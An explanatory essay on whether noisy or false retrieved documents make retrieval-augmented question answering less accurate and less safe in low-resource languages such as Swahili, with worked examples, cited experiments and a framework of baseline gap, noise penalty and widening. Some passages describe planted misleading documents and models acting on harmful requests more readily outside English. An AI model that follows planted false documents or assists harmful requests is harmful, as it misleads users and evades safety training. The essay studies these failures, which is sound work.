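# Retrieval-augmented question answering in low-resource languages when the retrieved documents are noisy: is it less reliable and less safe?

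## How retrieval-augmented question answering works, and what a low-resource language is

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step adds documents to a language model's input, and the model answers from them. A model without retrieval can draw only on what it learned from its training text, which stops at some date and covers many subjects thinly. Retrieval lets the system's operator add this morning's news, a ministry's health leaflets or all of Wikipedia without retraining the model. Chat assistants that search the web before replying work this way.

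RAG needs a useful collection of documents to search and a model trained on enough text in the user's language to understand what the search retrieves. English has plenty of text for both purposes, but most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have little for either and are usually called low-resource languages. RAG may well give a Swahili speaker worse answers than an English speaker even when the documents are faultless. Whether bad documents (irrelevant, false, contradictory or harmful ones) also do *more* damage in Swahili than in English is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

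### One question, from typing to answer

A user in Kigoma, a Tanzanian town on Lake Tanganyika, might type *Ziwa Tanganyika lina kina cha mita ngapi?* ("How many metres deep is Lake Tanganyika?"). The answer is about 1,470 metres. Swahili has close to a hundred million speakers, most of whom learned it as a second language, and it has more text online than most African languages, so this is a fairly easy test.

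Before anyone asks a question, the operator cuts the collection into passages of about a paragraph each and builds an index, a lookup structure that makes the passages quick to search. *Retrieval-augmented generation in multilingual settings* (Chirkova, Rau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps that follow. The system uses the question as a search query, either word for word or after a language model has rephrased it. A retriever compares the query with the passages in the index and returns a shortlist. Because a collection can contain tens of millions of passages, this comparison has to be fast, which makes it crude. A second model, the reranker, then takes the question together with one shortlisted passage at a time and scores each pair. This is slower but more precise, and the system keeps only the few passages that score best. The reranker can only reorder the shortlist, so if the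 retriever missed the one passage that gives the lake's depth, no later step can recover it.

The system then adds the passages it kept to the model's input, along with the question and some standing instructions. One instruction usually specifies the language of the reply, because models sometimes answer in English even when the question is in another language. Chirkova and colleagues also translated the instructions and had native or fluent speakers correct the translations. Some languages had no direct equivalent of "You are a helpful assistant".

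If one of the passages states the lake's depth (researchers call this a gold passage), the model should give that figure in Swahili. If the passages cover only the lake's fish and ferries, the model should tell the user that the documents do not contain the answer, which is called an abstention.

### Matching words and matching meanings

Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. The standard formula, BM25, gives a rare word such as *Tanganyika* much more weight than a common one such as *lina* ("has"). Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and the formula adjusts for length so that long passages don't rank higher just because they contain more words. BM25 needs no training, which suits a language with little data, but it matches words only by spelling. *Kina* in the question means "depth", but it also means "it has" after certain Swahili nouns. A passage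 about a village that has a school therefore scores too high, while a passage that puts the lake's bottom 1,470 metres below the surface without using the word *kina* scores too low.

Embedding search tries to compare texts by meaning. A neural network turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The operator computes the passage vectors once, in advance. When a question arrives, the network turns it into a vector too, and each passage is scored by the inner product of its vector and the question's, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfrIFact*, a fact-checking dataset in ten African languages and English, mention ranking sentences by cosine similarity, which is the inner product after both vectors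 are scaled to length one.

A good embedding model would find the passage about the lake's bottom without the word *kina*. But the model has to learn a language before it can place sentences in that language, and a common training set for retrievers, MS MARCO, consists of English search queries and passages. Many systems run both keyword and embedding searches. Zhang, Thakur and colleagues (2022) did this in *Making a MIRACL*, which presents a search benchmark covering 18 languages, including Swahili. They rescaled the scores of one keyword retriever and two embedding retrievers to run from 0 to 1, then averaged them.

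### Searching in Swahili or searching in English

So far the question and the collection have both been in Swahili. This is called in-language retrieval, or monolingual retrieval in much of the literature. In cross-language retrieval, the question is in one language and the passages are in another. Keyword search is close to useless for this, because the Swahili question about the lake would match an English collection only on the word *Tanganyika*. The system can instead translate the question into English first, or use a multilingual embedding model, which places a Swahili sentence near its English translation. It can also search a mixed collection, with passages in Swahili, English and other languages.

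The main reason to search outside one's own language is that another language may have far more text. MIRACL's Swahili collection, which is the Swahili Wikipedia as it stood in February 2019, holds 131,924 passages from 47,793 articles. The English collection holds 32.9 million passages from 5.8 million articles, about 249 times as many passages. The Swahili articles are also shorter, averaging under three passages each, compared with nearly six in English. The Swahili Wikipedia has since grown to more than 120,000 articles, and the English one to more than seven million.

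For many questions, then, the Swahili collection contains no answer for a retriever to find. Zhang and colleagues had to drop some questions because their annotators could find no relevant passage, even though native speakers had written the questions from Wikipedia prompts. The same shortage affects medicine. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes a set-up meant to give models half their documents in English and half in the language of the question, but the split was uneven for Basque and Kazakh.

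Chirkova and colleagues point out that information about a place or a culture often exists only in languages other than English. The English Wikipedia gives the depth of the lake, but probably not what the district council decided about fishing last month. Cross-language retrieval is also harder for the model, which must work out an answer from English passages and phrase it in Swahili.

### What a low-resource language lacks

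*Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) describes being low-resourced as a state that can change. Nothing in the grammar of Swahili, for example, makes it low-resource. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a survey of 150 papers, sorts the causes, which lie outside the language, into four groups: social and political conditions, such as whether schools and government use the language; human and digital resources, meaning speakers, linguists and access to devices; artifacts, such as text, linguistic descriptions and software; and the say that a community has over the technology for its own language. For a RAG system, a lack of artifacts is the first constraint.

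Training text is the most obvious of them. *A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism* (Huang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's training into pre-training on raw text, fine-tuning on instructions paired with suitable responses, and a final adjustment based on human feedback. A language can lack data at every stage. Raw text comes largely from the web, where English accounted for 49.5% of websites in August 2026 and Spanish, the next most common language, for 6.0%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Common Crawl, a non-profit whose web archive feeds many training sets, acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English. Even in FineWeb2, a web collection for languages other than English, African languages together make up less than 0.5% of more than four billion documents, against 13.3%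 for Russian alone, according to *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026). *AfriqueLLM* (2026) reports that FineWeb2 contains about 1.05 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Swahili, 732 million of Somali and 404 million of Amharic, whereas large models train on trillions of tokens.

The number of people who speak a language only partly predicts how many AI models exist for it. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the number of models, with both on a logarithmic scale. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million.

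Wikipedia is used both as training text and as the collection that RAG researchers usually search. All 53 African-language editions together hold less than 5% of its articles, according to the readiness report. Web search has gaps too, because it can return a page only if a crawler has fetched it. Papers in the *Zeno's Paradox* survey report that text in the languages they study is often not in a form that crawlers can collect, so a retriever can miss a document even if it exists in good Swahili.

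In safety training, developers use examples to teach a model to decline harmful requests. They also look for weak spots by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking the model. Most of the material is in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey of 144 safety datasets, of which 113 were exclusively in English.

Human raters could fill the gap, but they take time to find and cost money. For *Knowing When You Don't Know* (2023), a multilingual benchmark for abstention, the researchers interviewed and trained 31 native speakers and paid them $18.50 an hour. Hiring and data construction took about six months. Those annotators judged search results rather than safety, but a safety project has to recruit from the same pool and needs people willing to read unpleasant material all day. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) avoids the problem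 by using language models instead of human red-teamers to produce harmful requests in 60 languages from a small set of English ones.

Researchers who need to classify languages by available data often use the scheme from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). It sorts languages into six classes based on the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, which stands in for the amount of unlabelled text.

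| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Fijian | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Swahili, Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Afrikaans | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Vietnamese | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

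Researchers disagree on the threshold for calling a language low-resource. Some use only corpus size, measured by how many tokens or documents a language has in a large web collection. The readiness report combines corpus size with speaker numbers, translation quality and whether a national AI policy exists, and puts Swahili in the highest of its four groups.

### Reliable answers and safe answers

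A RAG system is reliable to the extent that it answers correctly when the passages contain the answer and abstains when they do not. It can fail by making up an answer, such as a depth for the lake when the passages are all about fish, or by abstaining when a passage contains the answer. A test has to check for both failures, because a system that always abstains would pass a test that only looked for made-up answers. In fact-checking, the equivalent of abstaining is to label a claim as lacking enough information, which is one of the three labels in *AfrIFact*, along with supported and refuted.

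The model may also answer 1,470 metres from memory when the passages are useless. That is a success on a test of accuracy but a failure on a test of abstention. The user in Kigoma has the right number but no document to check it against.

Safety means that the system gives no harmful help, and that when it refuses, it refuses for the right reason. A refusal is a reply that declines a request because the request is harmful. It can look just like an abstention or a failure to understand, and such failures are common enough in low-resource languages to matter. If someone asks in Wolof how to make a nerve agent and the model replies in English that it cannot help, it may have recognised the danger or it may not have understood the question. In the readiness report, Azime and colleagues automatically checked whether a model's reply was in the language of the prompt. A low score could mean a refusal,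 a switch to another language or a misunderstanding, and the score alone could not distinguish them. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) similarly criticises safety tests that rely on free-form replies for confusing unsafe behaviour with broken grammar in languages the model barely handles.

*How I Aligned Your Model* tests whether a model recognizes harm by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one in nearly the same words. A model that declines only the harmful request has probably recognized the harm. If it declines both, it may just be bad at Wolof, and it could start answering harmful requests as its Wolof improves.

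## What noisy and conflicting documents do to answers

A noisy document is any retrieved document that does not help the model answer correctly. The passages about fish and ferries are a mild case. A passage can also be wrong, out of date or barely readable, and two passages can contradict each other.

| Kind of noise | Example |
|---|---|
| Unrelated passage | A history of Android versions, retrieved for the question about Lake Tanganyika |
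| Distractor (on the topic, but without the answer) | A passage that gives the depth of Lake Malawi, about 700 metres |
| False statement | A web page that puts the depth of Lake Tanganyika at 470 metres |
| Documents that disagree | One leaflet gives 1,470 metres and another gives 1,310 |
| Outdated fact | A page from 2020 that names John Magufuli, who died in 2021, as Tanzania's president |
| Garbled text | A scan that turns 1,470 into 1,410, or a machine translation that renders *kina* as "it has" instead of "depth" |

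*Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2024) calls distractors "relevant retrieval noise", while many researchers call them hard negatives. People also plant misleading documents, which reach the model in the same way as documents with honest mistakes.

Most of the controlled experiments on noise use English questions and English documents. They measure the damage in a language the models know well.

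### Copying a near miss

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provided some of the early evidence by adding one irrelevant sentence, in many variations, to each of 100 school arithmetic problems. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. When the text also mentioned a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months, a model using one prompting method answered $960. With step-by-step reasoning, the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 fell from 95.0% to 72.4% when the irrelevant sentences were added, and it solved only 6 of the 100 problems in every variation tested.

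Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on RAG in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their benchmark, RGB, has 300 English and 300 Chinese questions about then-recent news, which the models were unlikely to know already. Each question comes with five documents from a web search, and the researchers varied how many were noisy, meaning that they lacked the answer. With no noisy documents, the 2023 version of ChatGPT got 96.33% of the English questions and 95.67% of the Chinese questions right. With four, it got 76.00% and 70.67% right.

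The noise penalty (the fall in a language's score when noisy documents are added to clean ones or replace them) was therefore about 20 points in English and 25 in Chinese. Five of the six models lost more in Chinese. But Chinese is not a low-resource language, and the researchers used a different embedding model to rank the documents in each language, so the larger Chinese penalty may reflect harder distractors.

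Many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones. One model was asked for Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2022, which was $18.76 billion, and gave the revenue from cars alone, $16.86 billion. When asked for the name of Apple's headset, it answered Apple Reality Pro, a name from pre-launch rumours, although another document had the real name, Vision Pro.

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, checked by hand whether such errors came from the passage, using a sample of questions that Llama-2-13B answered correctly without retrieval and wrongly with it. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of cases when the passage was a low-ranked search result and in 37% when it was a random passage. Copying seems to explain most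 of the errors caused by low-ranked results, but unrelated text can also lead to wrong answers that the text does not contain.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, found a way to put a number on how distracting a passage is. They give a model a question and one useless passage, with an instruction to output NO-RESPONSE if the passage lacks the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model does anything else:

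DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

They also had a language model write distractors of several types. Passages that only discussed a related topic did the least harm. The most distracting type named a wrong answer and hedged it. For example, the song "On the Road Again" comes from the film *Honeysuckle Rose*, but one passage said that many people wrongly believe it first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B, a small open model, received the gold passage and then this one, and answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

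Amiraz and colleagues tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Placing a hard distractor (one with a distracting effect above 0.8) next to the gold passage lowered the models' scores by 6 to 11 points, while a weak one (below 0.2) lowered them by at most about 5. The largest model still lost 6 points with a hard distractor.

Better search makes this problem worse in one respect. The irrelevant passages that a reranker moves to the top are more distracting than those that rank high without it, presumably because they look most like answers. A weak Swahili retriever might therefore return noise that is easier to ignore, which would slightly offset the harm from failing to retrieve passages that contain the answer. This is a guess, because Amiraz and colleagues tested only English, though they expect their findings to hold in other languages.

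### Following a false document

RGB also contains documents with factual errors. Chen and colleagues collected 100 questions per language, most of which ChatGPT could answer from memory, then replaced the correct answers in the retrieved documents with wrong ones. They warned ChatGPT that the documents might contain errors, but its accuracy still fell from 89% to 9% in English and from 91% to 17% in Chinese. It pointed out an error in at most 8% of cases.

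RAG is meant to make a model follow the retrieved documents, because the model's memory is often wrong. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT without documents gave 44.6% right answers and 44.4% wrong ones on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. A model that always preferred its memory when the two conflicted would reject documents that correct its mistakes as well as documents that are wrong.

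Xie and colleagues studied knowledge conflicts, which are contradictions between two documents or between a document and what the model learned in training. Earlier researchers had usually made false documents by swapping one name for another. This can produce a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument, and models tended to still answer Washington. Xie and colleagues instead had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting the wrong answer. One such passage describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and the site of a royal palace.

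When a passage like this was the only evidence, the eight models tested were highly receptive to it. When the input also contained a passage that agreed with what the model had learned, the model tended to keep its own answer. This helps only if that answer is correct, because otherwise the model keeps its mistake.

The result for swapped names seems to conflict with RGB, where Chen and colleagues also replaced only the answers but ChatGPT still followed the documents. One possible reason is that Xie and colleagues swapped names in text that the model itself had written around the original answer, which left many clues to that answer.

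Documents can conflict for reasons other than error. *ConflictRAG* (2026) sorts conflicts between documents into factual, temporal and opinion types. The page about Magufuli was correct when it was written, so the model has to compare dates rather than look for a mistake. When opinions differ, the best answer may be to report both. Few experiments seem to isolate the effect of outdated facts, so it is hard to say how much they harm answers. If the two documents are in different languages, the model may also favour one language.

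### Answering without an answer

In the RGB benchmark, ChatGPT declined to answer more often than the other five models when all the retrieved documents were noisy, but it did so in only 45% of English cases and 43.33% of Chinese ones. Another model was given documents about the 2018 Winter Olympics and asked who won the most medals in 2022. It answered Germany, but the correct answer was Norway.

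The instructions gave the exact sentence to use for abstaining. ChatGPT used it in 24.67% of English cases but only 5.33% of Chinese ones. The higher figures come from a second check, in which Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT judge whether each reply amounted to an abstention. Counting only the exact sentence would have suggested that the model hardly ever abstained in Chinese. A model may follow instructions even less exactly in a low-resource language, so counting exact matches could exaggerate a gap between languages or even create one.

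### Losing the gold passage, and the case for random text

Noise can also lower accuracy by separating the gold passage from the question. In *The Power of Noise* (2024), Llama 2 7B scored 56.4% on Natural Questions when it received only the gold passage. With 18 distractors added, it scored 37.8% when the gold passage was next to the question, 23.5% when it was at the far end of the input and 18.0% when it was in the middle.

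Surprisingly, in the same experiment, adding 14 random Wikipedia passages raised Llama 2's score to 58.6% when the gold passage was next to the question. Adding four random passages raised another model, MPT, from 21.5% to 29.3%.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiment, got the same effect and investigated its cause. The original prompt asked for at most five tokens, the software cut replies off after 15, and the input lacked the chat format the chat models were trained on. Under these conditions, Llama 3 scored 14.6% with the gold passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. This apparent benefit is misleading because nearly three-quarters of the replies contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by part of the instructions.

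Mazuryk and colleagues then used the chat format, allowed 100 tokens and removed the awkward instructions. Llama 3 scored 87.0% with the gold passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random passages added. Across five models, adding 14 random passages lowered scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Much of the apparent benefit of random passages in the original set-up had come from a prompt that lowered the score in the clean condition. A low clean score can also distort comparisons between languages. If a model already fails on clean Swahili documents, noise can't lower its score much further.

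### How much newer models still suffer

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added noise to 11 existing tests, including MultihopRAG, whose questions require facts from several documents. They had a language model write distractors to fit each question. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) used real documents as distractors. They took 270 questions about long reports, papers and manuals and surrounded the source document with up to four others of 10 to 40 pages each. The unrelated documents were about as long as the distractors, so length alone could not explain a difference in their effects.

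The table sets these results beside the older experiments that also tried both unrelated text and distractors. The figures are scores out of 100.

| Experiment | Model | No noise | Unrelated text | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, one sentence | code-davinci-002 | 95.0 | 80.7 | 63.1 |
| *The Power of Noise*, one passage, gold next to the question | Llama 2 7B | 56.4 | 48.6 | 42.8 |
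| Lee and colleagues, MultihopRAG | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| Lee and colleagues, MultihopRAG | DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| Luo and colleagues, four documents | gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| Luo and colleagues, four documents | gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| Luo and colleagues, four documents | grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Distractors usually do more harm than unrelated text, though DeepSeek-R1 is a clear exception. For gemini-3.5-flash, the difference between the two kinds of noise is four questions out of 270, too few to support a conclusion.

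Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 51 points to distractors, while the three models in the last rows lost between 1 and 6. Differences in the distractors probably explain much of this gap. Luo and colleagues screened out documents that contained the answer, but nobody had written the remaining ones to mislead a model on that particular question, and Amiraz and colleagues had already found that merely related passages are the easiest to ignore. Newer models may also have improved. The two experiments used different models and different distractors, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

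Extra reasoning does not reliably help. Lee and colleagues found that, with noisy input, accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. Giving a model search and other tools improved its results on clean input but worsened them on noisy input. *TRIO* (2026) reports that Search-R1, a reasoning-based system, scored 15.3% on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, when noise replaced one of five passages, and 1.4% when it replaced three. On a second test, its score fell only from 19.2% to 16.0%. Replacing passages also removes evidence, so the drop on MuSiQue may reflect missing facts as well as distraction.

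Noise can affect safety even when nobody intends harm. Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, fell from 94.0 to 60.5. In their discussion, Lee and colleagues attribute this drop to random documents, but their results list it under distractors and show a score of 90.0 with random documents. Documents with harmful content are another problem.

Luo and colleagues offer only indirect evidence about garbled text. They gave three models the source document alone, as either extracted text or page images, and all three scored 4 to 7 points higher with the images. Grok-4.3 scored 81.4% with images but 66.7% with PDF files, which it could not read directly, so outside software extracted the text first. The documents were in English, and the questions required only text and tables. Models could well do worse on a scanned health leaflet in Amharic.

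### Other reasons why results disagree

More noise lowers accuracy, but not evenly. In RGB, ChatGPT still scored 90% in English with three noisy documents out of five, and most of the loss came with the fourth, when only one document with the answer remained. On questions that required two facts, its score dropped earlier, from 55% to 34% with two noisy documents out of five.

Related text can help even when it does not contain the answer. Asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B leaned towards "love" or "football". *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that putting a sentence about Russian in Russia before the prompt moved the model towards "Spanish". The added sentence shows that the answer should be a language.

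Allowing models to abstain also changes their scores. When Mazuryk and colleagues supplied only the gold passage, the five models scored 3 to 11 points lower with a prompt that let them say they were unsure than with one that didn't. The prompt that allowed abstention also asked for short answers, so abstention may not account for the whole difference. Still, an experimenter who invites abstention can expect lower accuracy when the answer is present and perhaps fewer invented answers when it is absent. Experiments with different instructions can therefore give different noise penalties for the same model.

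### Remedies tested in English

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore irrelevant information. In tests by Shi and colleagues, this raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%. Lee and colleagues found that better prompts barely helped Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. Its average score fell slightly with random documents and rose slightly with distractors.

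Yoran and colleagues tried using a small second model to check whether the retrieved passage supports the answer. If it does not, the system uses the main model's answer without retrieval. This stopped retrieval from making answers worse, but it also threw out useful passages. The checker was trained on an English dataset, so a Swahili system would need a different checker.

They had more success with training. About 1,000 examples with a mix of good and bad passages taught Llama-2-13B to ignore irrelevant text. Given the top Google result, it scored 45.7%, compared with 42.4% for a model five times its size without this training. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, likewise found that training on strong distractors helps, including on problems unlike those in the training set.

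Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions with hard distractors, and its score on Natural Questions rose from 40.3% to 49.4%. Most of the gain came on questions without a gold passage, where accuracy rose from 12.8% to 32.0%. Correct answers to those questions had to come from the model's memory. Training of this kind could therefore make a system more accurate but less likely to indicate that its documents are useless.

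Training can also make results worse. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on noisy examples, its average across the 11 tests fell by 41% with random documents and 32% with distractors. They attributed this to the model forgetting other skills. Reinforcement learning worked better, especially with a reward for picking out the useful information. With distractors, it raised the average from 24.6 to 33.4, but the score on MultihopRAG rose only from 29.0 to 32.0. The untrained model scored 73.8 on that test with random documents, so most of the damage from distractors remained.

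Other researchers try to keep noise out of the input. *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (2026) surveys the options, which include rewriting the query, combining keyword and embedding search, and training retrievers to reject distractors. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) instead labels useless passages as negative evidence and uses them to guide further searches. Its scores on two English benchmarks barely fell when about 70% of the documents were noise, but the noise was random documents, which most newer models already handle fairly well.

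## Three answers to the question, and what each predicts

Research on whether noise does more damage in low-resource languages supports three answers. The compounding answer is that noise adds to a disadvantage these languages already have. The equal-harm answer is that noise does about the same damage in every language, and that low-resource languages are at a disadvantage because systems are worse at finding documents and writing replies in them. The measurement answer is that noise can appear to do more damage in either low-resource or high-resource languages, depending on what the experimenter counts.

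These are readings of the evidence, not schools to which researchers belong. One of the papers below supports two of them.

### Baseline gap, noise penalty and widening

An experimenter who wants to choose between these answers needs four scores: one for high-resource languages (H) and one for low-resource languages (L), each with clean documents and again with noisy ones. Three quantities follow, all in percentage points:

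Baseline gap = H(clean) − L(clean)

Noise penalty = clean score − noisy score, within one language group

Widening = noise penalty for L − noise penalty for H

In an invented example, noise lowers accuracy from 80% to 70% in high-resource languages and from 60% to 50% in low-resource ones. The baseline gap is 20 points, the noise penalty is 10 points in both groups, and the widening is zero. Low-resource users get the least accurate answers when the documents are noisy, but they were just as far behind with clean documents.

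Widening also equals the gap under noise minus the baseline gap. A researcher who tests only with noisy documents would find the 20-point gap in this example and could easily attribute it to the noise. *Exposing the Cracks* (2025) avoids this problem by testing controlled noise in high-, medium- and low-resource languages, but it studies translation rather than question answering.

For harmful replies, a higher rate is worse, so the noise penalty is the rise in that rate.

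### The case for compounding

A model has to detect that something is wrong with a document before it can reject it. It may do so from the wording (this passage is about Lake Malawi, not Lake Tanganyika), from what it learned earlier (Lake Tanganyika is much deeper than 470 metres) or from its safety training (this page explains how to hurt someone). Low-resource languages have less training material for all three.

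The best argument for compounding is that clean documents hide such weaknesses. If the only passage in the input gives the lake's depth, a model that reads Swahili poorly can copy the only number and be right. If a second passage about Lake Malawi adds another number, the model has to work out which lake each number belongs to. Part of the disadvantage would then appear only under noise, so the widening would be positive.

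*Not All Languages are Equal* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that models were generally better at extracting answers from documents in high-resource languages than in Arabic, which the paper treats as relatively low-resource. When documents in eight languages disagreed, the models favoured English. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models harmful requests with a link to a web page. On average, the models opened the page for 46.9% of requests in English and 67.4% in six other languages.

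Both findings fit the compounding answer, but neither measures whether the gap widens. Wu and colleagues show a baseline gap, and Nawal and colleagues show that models are less cautious at a step before they receive any document. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) describes a more direct test of the compounding answer's claim about stored knowledge. The test establishes what a model believes in each of ten languages, then gives it a document that contradicts the belief.

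A model's weakness in a language might also protect it from noisy documents. A false passage can mislead a model only if the model can extract the false answer from it, so a model with very poor Amharic may lose little accuracy when given an Amharic distractor. If so, noise and weak language ability should compound most in languages that the model handles passably.

### The case for equal harm

Distractors lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by 51 points in English, so a model can copy a plausible wrong answer even in a language it handles well. The cause may be how models treat their input in general, and it is not obvious why that would be worse in Swahili. If so, the low-resource disadvantage would have to arise before or after the model reads the documents.

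Studies have found problems both in retrieving documents and in writing answers from them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces most errors by six chatbots to retrieval, and links their poor results in Hindi to searches that returned English sources with different details. *VisR-Bench* (2025) reports lower retrieval accuracy in Arabic, Finnish and Vietnamese than in Spanish, Italian and German. *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2025) finds that models could use passages in other languages but often failed to answer in the language of the question. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the same failure. In *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering*, models did as well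 in low-resource languages as in the others when they received a mix of English and own-language documents.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Qi and colleagues also found that distractors do similar damage whatever language they are in. This finding compares distractors in the user's language with distractors in other languages, so it does not show that Swahili and English users are harmed equally. Hindi is also an awkward test case, because Nawal and colleagues group it with the higher-resource languages, while *Exposing the Cracks* calls it low-resource.

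Even if each noisy document does equal harm, users may not suffer equally, because a weak retriever returns noise more often. If search returns noisy documents for 10% of questions in high-resource languages and 50% in low-resource ones, the invented scores from before give average accuracies of 79% and 55%. The gap grows from 20 points to 24, although the widening is still zero because each noisy document does the same harm in both groups. A test of a live search system, such as the one by Suzgun and colleagues, mixes the two effects. Separating them requires giving both groups the same amount of noise.

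### The case that it depends on the measure

A model can score better in Swahili than in other languages on one measure and worse on another. In *Knowing When You Don't Know*, models were least likely to claim that useless passages contained an answer in Swahili and Yoruba. But one of the models, Mistral-7B, also missed answers that were in the passages more often in those two languages than in the others. A model that abstains whenever it is confused would produce both results.

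Safety scores have a similar problem. Nawal and colleagues found that small open models gave fewer harmful replies in lower-resource languages, but many of the harmless replies were unusable. Their main label counts an incoherent reply to a harmful request as non-harmful, while the scoring rules in *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety test for African languages, rate such a reply as low in safety. Changing the scoring rules could therefore reverse the gap between languages without any change in the model.

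The script of an answer can also affect its accuracy score. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) points out that exact-match scoring, which looks for the expected string of characters, marks a correct answer in another script as wrong.

The measurement answer, that it depends on the measure, is hard to refute, so it is useful only if it predicts which measures favour which group of languages. It implies that low-resource languages should look better on measures that reward a model for not answering, and worse on measures that require a usable reply.

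### What each answer predicts

The table assumes that both groups receive the same amount and kind of noise.

| Answer | Clean documents, high-resource | Clean documents, low-resource | Noisy documents, high-resource | Noisy documents, low-resource | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | High score | Lower score | Score falls | Score falls further | Positive |
| Equal harm | High score | Lower if the model must find documents or write the answer, otherwise similar | Score falls | Score falls about equally | About zero |
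| Measurement | High on most measures | Lower on some measures, equal or higher on others | Depends on the measure | Depends on the measure | Positive, zero or negative, depending on the measure |

### The same loss on three scales

"About equally" has no fixed meaning until someone names a scale. The invented scores give a different verdict on each of three common ones.

| Scale | High-resource loss (80% to 70%) | Low-resource loss (60% to 50%) | Who loses more |
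|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Share of the clean score | 12.5% | 16.7% | Low-resource |
| Log-odds | 0.54 | 0.41 | High-resource |

The second row divides the ten lost points by the starting score, 80 or 60. The third starts from the odds, which are the number of right answers for each wrong one. A score of 80% means odds of 4, because there are 80 right answers for 20 wrong ones. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

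Log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the proportion of right answers

For the high-resource group, the odds fall from 4 to 2.33, and the log-odds fall by 0.54, from 1.39 to 0.85. For the low-resource group, the odds fall from 1.5 to 1, and the log-odds fall by 0.41, from 0.41 to 0.

One reason to prefer the log-odds scale is that a ten-point drop can mean very different changes in the number of errors. A fall from 80% to 70% raises the wrong answers from 20 in a hundred to 30, an increase of half. A fall from 60% to 50% raises them from 40 to 50, an increase of a quarter. If noise had cut the low-resource group's odds by the same factor as the high-resource group's, its score would have dropped from 60% to 46.7%. The gap between the groups would then have widened by 3.3 points on the ordinary scale but stayed the same in log-odds.

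Each scale suits a different question. A health ministry can use points to see how many more people in a hundred will get a wrong answer. An engineer can use the share of the clean score to see how much of its success the system loses to noise. A researcher who assumes that noise multiplies the odds of a right answer by some factor can use log-odds to check whether that factor is the same across languages.

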